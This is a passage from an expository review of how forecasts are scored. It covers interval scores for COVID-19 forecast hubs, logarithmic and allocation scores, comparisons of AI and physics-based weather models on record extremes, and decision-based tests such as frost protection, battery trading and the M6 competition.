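The ensemble had the best score, 39% below the baseline's, and was the only model within five percentage points of nominal coverage at both levels. It rarely made the best forecast, but it ranked in the top half of models more than three-quarters of the time. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location.

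Coverage alone would have been a poor guide to the other models. The epiforecasts ensemble had nearly the same coverage as the baseline, but its WIS was more than three times as bad. The USC model's WIS was 25% better than the baseline's, mainly because its central forecasts were closer to the outcomes, yet almost half of all outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals. Reporting coverage alongside WIS revealed this problem, which would have badly misled a planner who chose the model for its WIS and relied on those intervals.

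Only 11 models had a better average WIS than the baseline one week ahead, compared with 19 at four weeks. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* warns that repeating recent values can earn a reasonably good WIS, because sudden changes may be rare over short periods. A low WIS therefore means little unless it is compared with the WIS of a simple forecast.

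The models were least reliable when deaths were changing quickly. They generally predicted too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as it fell. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. Cramer and colleagues warned against ranking models only on their performance at turning points, a practice that has the same problem as judging forecasters only after disasters.

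The WIS remains widely used. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same eleven intervals as the Hub and also reports the interval score for the 80% interval.

### Large places and logarithmic scales

Like the CRPS, the WIS has the same units as the outcome, so large states and the peaks of waves dominate its average. Cramer and colleagues therefore left national totals out of their averages.

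Bracher and colleagues defended this weighting, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, because larger outbreaks matter more to public health. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues replied that the weighting neglects other things users may care about, such as early warning of a rise from low numbers. They suggested also scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale.

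Epidemics tend to grow by multiplication, which is another reason to score forecasts on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a town has 100 cases this week and 200 next week. One forecaster expected no growth and predicted 100, while another expected two doublings and predicted 400. Each was wrong by one doubling, but their absolute errors are 100 and 200. On a logarithmic scale, both errors are ln 2, or about 0.69. More generally, the error on this scale is the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast period.

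The analyst has to take logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before calculating the score. The score stays proper because this is equivalent to asking for a forecast of the outcome's logarithm. Taking the logarithm of the score itself makes it improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues where the true standard deviation was 1 on the logarithmic scale, forecasters scored better under this incorrect method by reporting 0.9.

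Bosse and colleagues tested the method on seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, covering 32 locations between March 2021 and December 2022. On the original scale, the weighted interval score for the ensemble's two-week-ahead case forecasts rose about 7.5-fold when the median forecast rose tenfold. On the logarithmic scale, typical scores for medians of 10 and 100,000 differed by a factor of only about two.

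Switching to the logarithmic scale seldom changed how models ranked on a single forecast, but it noticeably changed their average rankings. On the original scale, the largest penalties came from predicting further growth after a wave had peaked, whereas failing to predict a new rise mattered more on the logarithmic scale. The ILM-EKF model rose in the rankings for case forecasts because its overpredictions counted for less. The European ensemble ranked first on both scales.

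Logarithms cause problems when counts are near zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and outcome before taking logarithms. When they added only 0.001 instead, the smallest locations had the most influence on the average score, and when they added a very large number, the results resembled those on the original scale. Some of the European baseline's 50% intervals for Germany included zero, which made them extremely wide on the logarithmic scale and worsened its score.

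The right scale, original or logarithmic, depends on the user. A national agency deciding how many ventilators to buy needs to know absolute errors, while one watching for new outbreaks may care more about growth rates. Bosse and colleagues recommended using the logarithmic scale alongside the original, and *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections* used both for hospital admissions, occupancy and deaths in England.

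### Sharing out hospital beds

Changing the scale affects which errors count most but doesn't connect the score to a particular decision. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) built a score around the decision of how to share limited medical supplies between places.

Suppose an official has five spare beds for two small hospitals, North and South. A forecaster gives these probabilities for the number of patients who will need a spare bed.

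| Chance that at least this many patients need a bed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90% | 60% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| South | 95% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

The official can allocate the beds one at a time, sending each wherever it is most likely to be needed. The first goes to South (95%), and the next four go to North (90%), South (80%), North (60%) and South (50%). North ends up with two beds and South with three. The expected number of patients without a bed is the sum of the remaining probabilities, 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.65. Moving a bed from North to South would raise that number by 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, as would moving one from South to North.

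For larger numbers, the same reasoning leads to a simple rule. If one hospital has a higher chance of a shortage than another, moving a bed to it reduces the expected unmet need. The best allocation therefore gives every hospital the same chance of a shortage, as far as whole beds allow. Each hospital i receives the quantile of its predictive distribution F_i at a common level τ, chosen so that the allocations add up to the number of beds K:

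F₁⁻¹(τ) + F₂⁻¹(τ) + … = K.

Once the true needs are known, the allocation score is the unmet need minus the unavoidable part. If North turns out to need one bed and South five, South is two beds short. One shortage was unavoidable because six patients needed five beds, so the forecast scores 1. A forecast that led the official to give North one bed and South four would have scored 0. The allocation score is proper, like other scores built from a decision.

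Gerding and colleagues applied the score to Hub forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions during the Omicron wave. They imagined an official with 15,000 units of a medical resource to share among the states, and assumed that each new patient needed one unit. The table shows six of the ten models, using forecasts made two weeks earlier for 3 January 2022, when there were 19,581 admissions.

| Model | Avoidable unmet need | Rank | Average WIS | Rank |
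|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 1 | 133 | 4 |
| Hub ensemble | 873 | 2 | 159 | 5 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 3 | 91 | 1 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 8 | 102 | 2 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 9 | 129 | 3 |
| UVA-Ensemble | 2,469 | 10 | 213 | 10 |

CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, which worsened its WIS, but they reflected the relative needs of the states well. JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to the outcomes in many states, but allocations based on them would have given too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California.

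The differences were smaller over 13 weeks. The same four models led under both scores, although the one with the best WIS, JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, came fourth on allocation. More worryingly, eight of the nine models did worse than sharing supplies by population, which requires no forecast and had an average avoidable unmet need of 464. The Hub ensemble did better, at 389. The WIS could not have shown this, because an allocation by population has no predictive distribution to score.

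The allocation score can fail to penalize errors that affect every place in the same proportion. In an example by Gerding and colleagues, needs in two places have exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4, and the best split of resources is one to four. A forecast with means of 2 and 8 leads to the same split and the same score, although it predicts twice the need. An official deciding whether to open a field hospital would need to know which forecast was right, and the WIS would help distinguish them.

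The score also depends on the supply. If there is far too little or more than enough, almost any reasonable allocation does about equally well. When the supply is uncertain, one can average the score over a range of values of K. For the January forecasts, the rankings were fairly stable across supply levels.

The score simplifies real allocation decisions. It counts every unmet need equally and leaves out fairness, transport and the possibility of obtaining more supplies. It also applies only to supplies that don't affect how many people fall ill, which excludes vaccines that prevent infection. The teams had not known that their forecasts would be scored this way. Because they had submitted only 23 quantiles, Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution, and showed that doing this afterwards makes the score improper. Gerding and colleagues suggested that a future hub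 announce the score in advance and ask teams to submit their allocations directly.

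## Weather models trained on squared error, from 2022

Developers of AI weather models use a score to train their models, whereas Gerding and colleagues' allocation score was new to the epidemic forecasters. The developers adjust a model's internal numbers to make its average penalty on decades of past weather as low as they can. If the penalty is squared error, the resulting model forecasts the mean.

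Since early 2022, machine-learning weather models have caught up with physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and overtaken them on many measures. According to *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), the first generation, including Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi, produced single forecasts and was trained to minimise mean squared error.

### Blurring and the double penalty

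Suppose a storm will hit one of five neighbouring districts, all equally likely, bringing winds of 25 m/s there and leaving 5 m/s in the other four. If a forecaster puts the storm in the wrong district, her forecast is 20 m/s too high there and 20 m/s too low where the storm strikes. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Her squared error, averaged over the five districts, is 160, but it would have been 80 if she had forecast no storm.

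| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Storm in one district, picked at random | 128 | 6.4 |
| No storm, 5 m/s everywhere | 80 | 4.0 |
| The mean, 9 m/s everywhere | 64 | 6.4 |
| Ensemble with the storm in each district in a fifth of its members | 64 (for its mean) | 3.2 |

The mean has the lowest expected squared error of any single forecast, but it describes a breezy day that can't happen. A state drawn at random from the correct distribution has twice the expected squared error, because the draw and the outcome both vary around the mean. Its root mean squared error is therefore about 41% higher, although both forecasts are based on the same information.

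Blurring gets worse with time because small errors in the starting state grow. One day ahead, the possible weather maps are nearly alike, so their average still looks realistic. Two weeks ahead, they differ so much that averaging removes most of the detail. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) show this in *GenCast* for Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GraphCast's humidity map was already blurry one day ahead and much blurrier 15 days ahead. It resembled the average of 50 individually sharp forecasts from their own model.

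Averaging also makes winds too weak. If a westerly and an easterly wind of 10 m/s are equally likely, the mean wind is zero, but the wind speed will be 10 m/s either way. Price and colleagues found a large bias of this kind in GraphCast.

Early comparisons with physics-based models could therefore mislead in either direction. The physics-based model was usually HRES, the high-resolution single forecast of the weather centre ECMWF. Because HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, squared error puts it at a disadvantage against a forecast of the mean. HRES gains the advantage when analysts score only the cases where an extreme occurred. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues did this in 2026 for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and HRES beat the AI models. The AI models' errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that such models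 can't extrapolate. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the mean falls further short as one selects more extreme outcomes.

### Training on the CRPS and by diffusion

In the storm example, the ensemble has the best CRPS, and each of its members contains a storm at full strength. A model trained on the CRPS can therefore score well without blurring its individual forecasts.

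Lang and colleagues trained a version of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in this way. They ran the network several times from the same starting state, adding different random noise each time, then adjusted it to lower the CRPS of this small ensemble against the weather that followed. The finer-resolution of their two versions used only two members in training, to reduce computation. The ordinary CRPS is noticeably biased with so few members, so they started from the "fair" CRPS, which corrects for this.

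If three of four ensemble members match the outcome exactly, the fair CRPS is zero wherever the fourth lies, so training on it does not move the fourth closer to the outcome. Lang and colleagues therefore used a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS.

From February to September 2024, the new model's 50-member forecasts scored 5 to 20% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on CRPS and other measures for most variables above the surface. Its members showed no visible blurring even ten days ahead. The new model did worse in the stratosphere, where the training gave errors little weight. Its rainfall forecasts were better for about eight days and worse towards the end of the 15-day range. For some variables, its members differed too much from one another.

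A good CRPS at each location doesn't guarantee realistic maps. An ensemble that gave each of the five districts an independent 20% chance of a storm would also score 3.2 m/s, even though about a third of its members would contain no storm. Detecting this problem requires checking the maps separately or scoring quantities that combine several places.

GenCast, developed by Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, the type behind many AI image generators. It starts from random noise and, given the two previous states of the atmosphere, refines the noise in steps into a possible state 12 hours ahead. Repeating this process 30 times produces a 15-day forecast, and using different noise produces a different ensemble member. On forecasts for 2019, a year outside the training data, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble for 97.4% of 1,320 combinations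 of variable, altitude and lead time. It did about as well on averages and maxima over regions from 120 to 3,828 km across, which suggests that its maps were also realistic. An ensemble of GraphCast forecasts run from slightly altered starting states beat ECMWF's ensemble on only 27% of the combinations and was consistently overconfident.

Price and colleagues also calculated relative economic value, the share of the possible savings that a user obtains. For heat that occurs about once in seven years, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 obtained 1.9 times as much value from GenCast as from ECMWF's ensemble one day ahead. For tropical cyclones and a ratio of 0.01, GenCast's value was 11% higher one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five. However, they scored GenCast against ERA5 and the ensemble against ECMWF's operational analysis, which are different estimates of the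 true weather. An analysis combines observations with a short forecast to estimate the state of the atmosphere on a grid. ERA5 is a reanalysis, which ECMWF produces for past decades with one consistent system.

By late 2026, weather centres were using AI models in their daily work. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, describe two probabilistic models as operational: WeatherGen, a version of GenCast, and WeatherNext 2, which its developers trained on the CRPS. ECMWF has newer systems. Its *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead, and its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) described bringing a system that needs no initial analysis into real-time use.

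### The potential CRPS

Many archives still contain only single-valued forecasts, so analysts need a fair way to compare them. Gneiting's earlier advice was to announce the score or name the functional. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues still consider this the better procedure in general, but explain in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025; journal publication 2026) why it fails here. Announcing the score helps only the AI models, because their developers can train on it, while physics-based models cannot be trained this way. The usual comparisons also use raw physics-based output, which weather services correct statistically before they publish it.

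The proposed solution is to convert every model's output into distributions using isotonic regression, then score the distributions. Arnold and colleagues used the same method to split the CRPS into components. It assumes only that a higher model output never lowers the probability of exceeding any given value.

| Model output (°C) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (°C) | 11 | 15 | 13 | 18 |
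| Fitted distribution | 11 for certain | 13 or 15, 50% each | 13 or 15, 50% each | 18 for certain |
| CRPS (°C) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the threshold of 13 °C, coding outcomes at or below it as 1 and the others as 0 gives the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0. The chance of staying at or below 13 °C should not rise with the model output, so the second and third values are both replaced by their average, 0.5. Repeating this for every threshold gives the four distributions. The average of their scores, 0.25 °C, is the potential CRPS. The worst possible value for these outcomes is 1.44 °C, which a model would get if it always issued the same number.

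Only the order of the outputs matters, so a model that predicted 20, 30, 40 and 50 °C would also get 0.25 °C. In a simulation, Gneiting and colleagues made three forecasts from the same distributions, using the mean, the median and the 90% quantile. Their root mean squared errors were 7.6, 7.8 and 12.5, but all three had a potential CRPS of 3.52, as they should, because they contain the same information.

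Gneiting and colleagues applied potential CRPS to worldwide forecasts for 2020, one to ten days ahead. When ECMWF's operational analysis served as both the starting point for all models and the truth, GraphCast had the best score for surface pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES for pressure and wind, but HRES did better for temperature. GraphCast's lead is therefore not just a result of scoring it on squared error, the measure used in its training.

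Potential CRPS is somewhat optimistic because the method fits the distributions to the same outcomes it then uses for scoring, but a real ensemble has the advantage of using more information than one number per place. These effects roughly cancelled for HRES, whose potential CRPS was close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble. Potential CRPS is also unaffected by any error that leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged. If a model halved every wind speed, its potential CRPS would stay the same, but a harbour master reading the raw output would be badly misled.

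### The same forecasts under three measures

Biegert, Allen and colleagues extended the measure to extremes in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026). They fitted distributions in the same way but scored them with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only errors beyond a chosen threshold. They used about 20 million forecasts in 2020 for each model, variable and lead time, with ERA5 as the truth. The ranking of the models hardly changed as the threshold rose from ordinary values to records. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable, type of record and lead time, including rain records.

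This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. In October, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the conflict by applying several measures to the same forecasts for 2022. HRES generally came first for heat, cold and wind when squared error was computed only on observed records. It did much worse than all three AI models at longer lead times on a threshold-weighted squared error that also counts false alarms. Results were mixed on the weighted potential CRPS, with HRES no longer consistently ahead.

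| Model | Share of heat records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught more records partly because it predicted far more of them. Scoring only observed records ignores false alarms, which made up 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted squared error for heat. But the threshold-weighted error penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and outcome are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides, as in the earlier rainfall example. It is therefore a poor way to choose a model for a town that worries more about missing a heatwave than about a needless warning.

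Splitting the scores into parts showed that the models distinguished dangerous days from ordinary ones about equally well, except for Pangu-Weather, which was consistently weaker. Most of the differences in score came from miscalibration. This only partly matches the June result, because GraphCast's clear lead over HRES in the weighted potential CRPS did not recur. The October study covered land instead of the whole globe, used a finer grid and took ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, which may slightly favour HRES.

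The weighted potential CRPS uses isotonic regression, which can give probability only to outcomes in the data used to fit it. A service that fitted it to past weather would therefore give every future record a probability of zero, whichever model it used. The June results show that the model output contains information about records, but a service would need another method to turn that information into warnings.

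### Probabilistic forecasts of record heat

Wessel and colleagues avoided the conversion by comparing models that already issue distributions. Their October 2026 study covers forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, on a 0.25° grid. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for that place, month and hour. They compared WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, raw and after a standard statistical correction. They used the operational analysis as the truth.

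| | Raw ensemble | Corrected ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in CRPS, all temperatures | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in Brier score, records | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed for each one forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The last row covers all lead times, and the others cover forecasts three days ahead. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, but this was because it predicted records too often, and its Brier score was worse. For record heat, both AI models were better calibrated than either physics-based version. This is reassuring for WeatherNext 2, because Buchweitz and colleagues proved that the CRPS penalises overconfidence less than underconfidence.

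During the heatwave of 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature in London was higher than any member of the raw ensemble had forecast 36 or 12 hours earlier. The AI models, especially WeatherGen, still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

Van Velthoven and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using four AI ensembles, a coarser 1.5° grid and ERA5 as the truth. For record heat, the AI models' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18 to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's two days ahead, and 2 to 10% better ten days ahead. All four also did better on record cold, but one of them, a small version of GenCast, did worse than the physics-based ensemble for wind.

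They also found that about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in forecasts two days ahead came from occasions when no heat record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but this improvement does little for a health service that wants better warning of the records themselves. The other three models improved both when records were broken and when they were not.

The AI models' advantage for heat grew to between 55 and 62% at thresholds two local standard deviations beyond the old record. This is weak evidence, because only 28 observed cases exceeded those thresholds, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times too often, so part of the AI models' growing advantage comes from the ensemble's errors.

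### What depends on the reference data and the grid

The two studies of probabilistic models both found that AI ensembles can beat a leading physics-based one on record heat, but the result depended on the reference data. When Wessel and colleagues replaced the operational analysis with ERA5, most of the AI advantage disappeared. The physics-based ensemble then had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, although the AI models led at three and a half days. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the reverse. Three of their four AI models were trained on ERA5 and started from it, and these generally lost their lead at the record threshold when scored against the operational analysis.

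A model tends to reproduce the features of the data it learned from. For example, the operational analysis has a finer grid than ERA5 and shows temperature differences in mountains that ERA5 smooths out. If a model is trained to reproduce these differences, doing so improves its score against the operational analysis and worsens its score against ERA5.

ERA5 and the operational analysis differ on which events were records. In Wessel and colleagues' data for 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. On Van Velthoven and colleagues' coarser grid, with records defined over a longer period, ERA5 has more heat records than the operational analysis, 5,129 against 3,514. A claim that a model predicts records well is therefore incomplete without the reference data, the grid and the years that defined the records.

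Scored against observations from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days. WeatherGen improved on it by 7% and 16%. This is the best evidence that the AI models' advantage is real, since neither had trained directly on station data, but the advantage at three days is less than half as large as when forecasts are scored against the operational analysis. About half of the station records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, and over 60% exceeded every member of the physics-based one.

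Both studies cover a single year and use temperatures at two fixed hours of the day, so they can miss the hottest moment. They used the physics-based ensemble as it was in 2022, before ECMWF refined its grid. A few large heatwaves shape the regional results. The studies also do not settle whether AI models can extrapolate, because a record for London may resemble weather in Madrid that is already in the training data, and an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere does not necessarily break any local record. Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining the models without extreme events, which would test extrapolation more directly.

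The reference data will also change soon. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) announced a successor to ERA5, with the first data expected towards the end of 2027. Analysts will then have to recalculate the local records, and some of these rankings may change even if the forecasts do not.

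## Tests of whether better scores bring better decisions, 2022 to 2026

Most comparisons of AI and physics-based weather models compare only their scores. A few researchers, in weather and other fields, have also studied what people would do with the forecasts and how their decisions would turn out. According to *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), neither electricity forecasting nor forecasting in general had a standard procedure for testing the economic effect of forecasts.

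### Decision calibration and the cost gap

People who act on a forecast want low losses, but they also want to know in advance how large those losses will be. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) addresses the second need with a property called decision calibration. Forecasts are decision-calibrated for a given group of users if the losses those users should expect, based on the forecasts, match the losses they incur on average.

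Let c(a, y) be the cost of action a when the outcome is y, and let a(F) be the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast F. Before the outcome is known, the user can calculate the expected cost of a(F) by assuming that the outcome follows F. Averaging this over many occasions gives her expected cost, C_exp. Averaging c(a(F), y) over the same occasions gives her actual cost, C_obs. The cost gap is

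C_gap = |C_exp − C_obs|.

The table applies this to the strawberry grower, who can protect a crop worth 1,000 euros for 100 euros. Anna's forecasts over 100 nights are the same as before. On the 60 nights when Anna says 5%, a colleague says 2%, and their other forecasts are the same.

| Forecasts | Expected cost per night | Actual cost per night | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: 5%, 25%, 60% | 70 | 70 | 0 |
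| Colleague: 2%, 25%, 60% | 52 | 70 | 18 |
| 20% every night | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The colleague's forecasts lead the grower to the same decisions as Anna's, but with them she will set aside too little money for lost crops. The constant forecast has no cost gap, but it costs her 30 euros a night more than Anna's because she always covers the crop. A small gap therefore means a user can trust her budget, but she also has to look at the actual cost to find out whether she is making good decisions.

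Zhao and colleagues' full definition is stricter, requiring each user's expected and actual losses to match under her own decision rule and under the rule of anyone else in the group. Her own rule has the lowest expected loss by construction. Because expected and actual losses match, it also has the lowest actual loss, so she could not do better by borrowing another user's rule. The constant forecast passes even this test, so Zhao and colleagues also require that recalibrating a forecast should not worsen its squared error.

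If the group includes every possible user, decision calibration is the same as auto-calibration, which requires outcomes to follow each distribution across the occasions when the forecaster issues it. The data needed to check this can grow exponentially with the number of categories. Zhao and colleagues proved that far less data is enough if users choose among a limited number of actions. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) showed that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions.

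Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a model that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories. A hypothetical hospital used the model's probabilities to decide whether to treat each patient. The hospital's losses were generally much higher than the probabilities implied, but after recalibration the predicted and actual losses almost matched. In tests with 500 randomly generated loss functions, recalibration also narrowed the gap between predicted and actual losses, but it reduced the actual losses only slightly.

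### Frost, heat and wind power in Europe

Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, applied these ideas to two 50-member weather ensembles: ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and ArchesWeatherGen, a diffusion model trained on ERA5. They compared forecasts for Europe in 2021, up to 15 days ahead, on a 1.5° grid.

Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions for weather decisions, so they invented some. In the frost task, plants die at or below a threshold temperature and are safe at least 3 °C above it, with costs changing steadily in between. The researchers varied the threshold from −4 to 4 °C to represent hardy and delicate crops, and varied the cost of a missed frost relative to that of needless protection. The heat task has the same form, with thresholds from 30 to 38 °C. In the wind task, the operator of an offshore wind farm either switches the turbines off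 or promises to deliver one of ten amounts of power and pays a penalty for any shortfall.

The learned model and the physics-based ensemble had similar CRPS values for temperature and wind, although the learned model was slightly worse for night-time temperature seven and ten days ahead. The table shows how their results differed in the decision tasks.

| Task | Days ahead | Actual cost | Cost gap |
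|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, low thresholds | 15 | up to 15% lower | up to 19% smaller |
| Frost, high thresholds | 15 | up to 11% higher | up to 15% larger |
| Heat, high thresholds | 10 | up to 9% lower | up to 18% smaller |
| Wind power | 1 to 15 | slightly lower | small differences in both directions |

A grower of hardy plants should therefore have preferred the learned model, and a grower of delicate ones the physics-based ensemble. They could not have learned this from the CRPS because it averages over all temperatures, so an advantage in severe cold can offset a weakness in mild cold. Murphy diagrams were designed to show such reversals. Comparing the decision tasks with a Brier score for temperatures below each grower's threshold would have been fairer than comparing them with the CRPS.

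Raeth and Ludwig suggest that wind power was different because the operator has to choose among amounts across the whole range, and errors anywhere in that range cost about the same. The task resembles the CRPS, which also gives weight to the whole range.

The actual costs are better evidence than the cost gaps. Raeth and Ludwig calculated a gap for each observation and averaged the sizes, so that errors in opposite directions could not cancel. But this counts ordinary luck as an error. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives frost a 5% chance. The strawberry grower leaves her crop uncovered and expects to lose 50 euros. She then loses either nothing or 1,000 euros, so the gap between her expected and actual loss is either 50 or 950 euros. The average gap is 95 euros, even though the forecast is perfect. If the forecaster says 0% instead, the average gap falls to 50 euros. For an uncovered crop,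 this measure is the absolute score from the rain example, which encourages exaggeration. The actual cost is a proper score, like any score built from a decision.

The percentages in the table are also the largest differences among many combinations of threshold and cost, so a typical user would have seen smaller ones. Raeth and Ludwig scored the learned model against ERA5 and the physics-based ensemble against ECMWF's own analysis, which can favour either model. Their simulated users know their costs exactly, trust the forecast completely and always choose the best action. The study shows that the better model can depend on the decision, but a real fruit grower could not use it to choose between the two models.

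### Battery profits at real electricity prices

In an electricity market, researchers can use actual prices instead of invented costs. The owner of a large battery buys power when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive, and must choose the hours a day ahead. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, studied how the owner's profit depends on the quality of price forecasts.

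One study produced 192 sets of hourly forecasts for the German market, using three types of model in eight versions each. It fitted every version to seven different lengths of past data, from eight weeks to four years, and also averaged the seven results. For a test period from 2020 to 2024, it described each set of forecasts by seven statistical measures and calculated the profits of two hypothetical 3-megawatt-hour batteries, one that charges in an hour and one that takes three.

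Profit was only weakly correlated with root mean squared error and mean absolute error. It was more strongly related to measures of how closely the forecasts followed the shape of the daily price curve. To see how this can happen, suppose the faster battery can trade at only four times of day, and two forecasters predict the prices in euros per megawatt-hour.

| | 3 am | Noon | 6 pm | 9 pm | Mean absolute error | Profit in euros |
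|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 20 | 30 | 70 | 60 | – | – |
| First forecaster | 45 | 55 | 95 | 85 | 25 | 73 |
| Second forecaster | 28 | 24 | 63 | 67 | 7 | 13 |

The first forecaster's prices are always 25 euros too high, but she identifies the cheapest and most expensive hours. The second forecaster's prices are much closer to the actual ones, but they lead the owner to buy at noon and sell at 9 pm. The profit calculations use Maciejowska and colleagues' assumptions about energy losses and an operating cost of 11.63 euros per megawatt-hour for both charging and discharging.

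Squared error is consistent for the mean, which is the right functional here. The owner's profit is proportional to the prices, so perfect forecasts of each hour's mean price would lead her to the best hours on average. But these forecasts are imperfect, and an error that is the same in every hour costs the owner nothing, while squared error penalises it in full. Patton had made the general point that naming the functional does not settle how imperfect forecasts should rank.

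Other users, such as a factory budgeting for its electricity, do need the right price level and would lose by relying on the first forecaster. Maciejowska and colleagues note that firms often buy forecasts from outside and share them among departments with different aims, such as generation, trading and risk management. They therefore recommend adding measures of shape to the usual error measures when selecting a forecast for battery trading.

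This study uses real prices but hypothetical batteries, and assumes that the batteries' trades don't change the market price. It also covers only point forecasts. *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (2024) reported finding no earlier study that linked statistical and economic performance for probabilistic forecasts of electricity prices.

### Forecasts and investments in the M6 competition

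Simulated users always act on the forecast, whereas the M6 competition asked people to make both the forecasts and the decisions. It was the sixth in a series that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in the 1980s, and it offered $300,000 in prizes. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes its design and results.

The competition covered 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds over twelve four-week periods, from March 2022 to February 2023. For each asset, teams gave the probabilities that its return would be in the lowest fifth of the hundred, the second fifth and so on. The organisers judged these forecasts by the ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for ordered categories. The benchmark was 0.16, the score a team would get by giving each fifth a 20% chance.

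Teams also submitted a portfolio, in which they could bet on prices rising or falling. The organisers divided its return by the standard deviation of its daily returns, so that a team could not win simply by taking more risk. The benchmark was an equal investment in all hundred assets.

Of the 163 teams that took part from the beginning, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark and 47 beat the investment benchmark. Eleven teams did both, about as many as one would expect if the two abilities were unrelated (38 × 47/163 ≈ 11). Among the 138 teams that submitted forecasts different from the benchmark, the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was 0.04.

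Makridakis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 among the top fifth of teams, ranked by their combined results. However, the correlation was only 0.12 among the top 5%, and selecting teams by the same two results being compared can distort the correlation.

Good forecasts may still help investors, despite the competition's results. First, the forecasts were barely better than guessing. None of the eleven teams that beat both benchmarks improved on the forecasting benchmark by more than 2.2%, which left them little skill to exploit when investing. Second, many teams seem not to have based their portfolios on their forecasts, judging by the organisers' comparison of the assets each team ranked highly with those it bought. Third, the forecasts covered only how assets would rank against one another. A team could correctly identify the twenty best assets, buy them, and still lose money if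 the whole market fell. Risk also depends on whether assets rise and fall together, which can't be worked out from separate forecasts for each asset.

The record was also short, covering only twelve periods in one year. Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted new forecasts every period, and 39 never changed their first submission. The competition tested whether the same people are good at forecasting and investing. Testing the value of the forecasts themselves would require applying the same investment rule to every team's probabilities.

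### Betting against a market price

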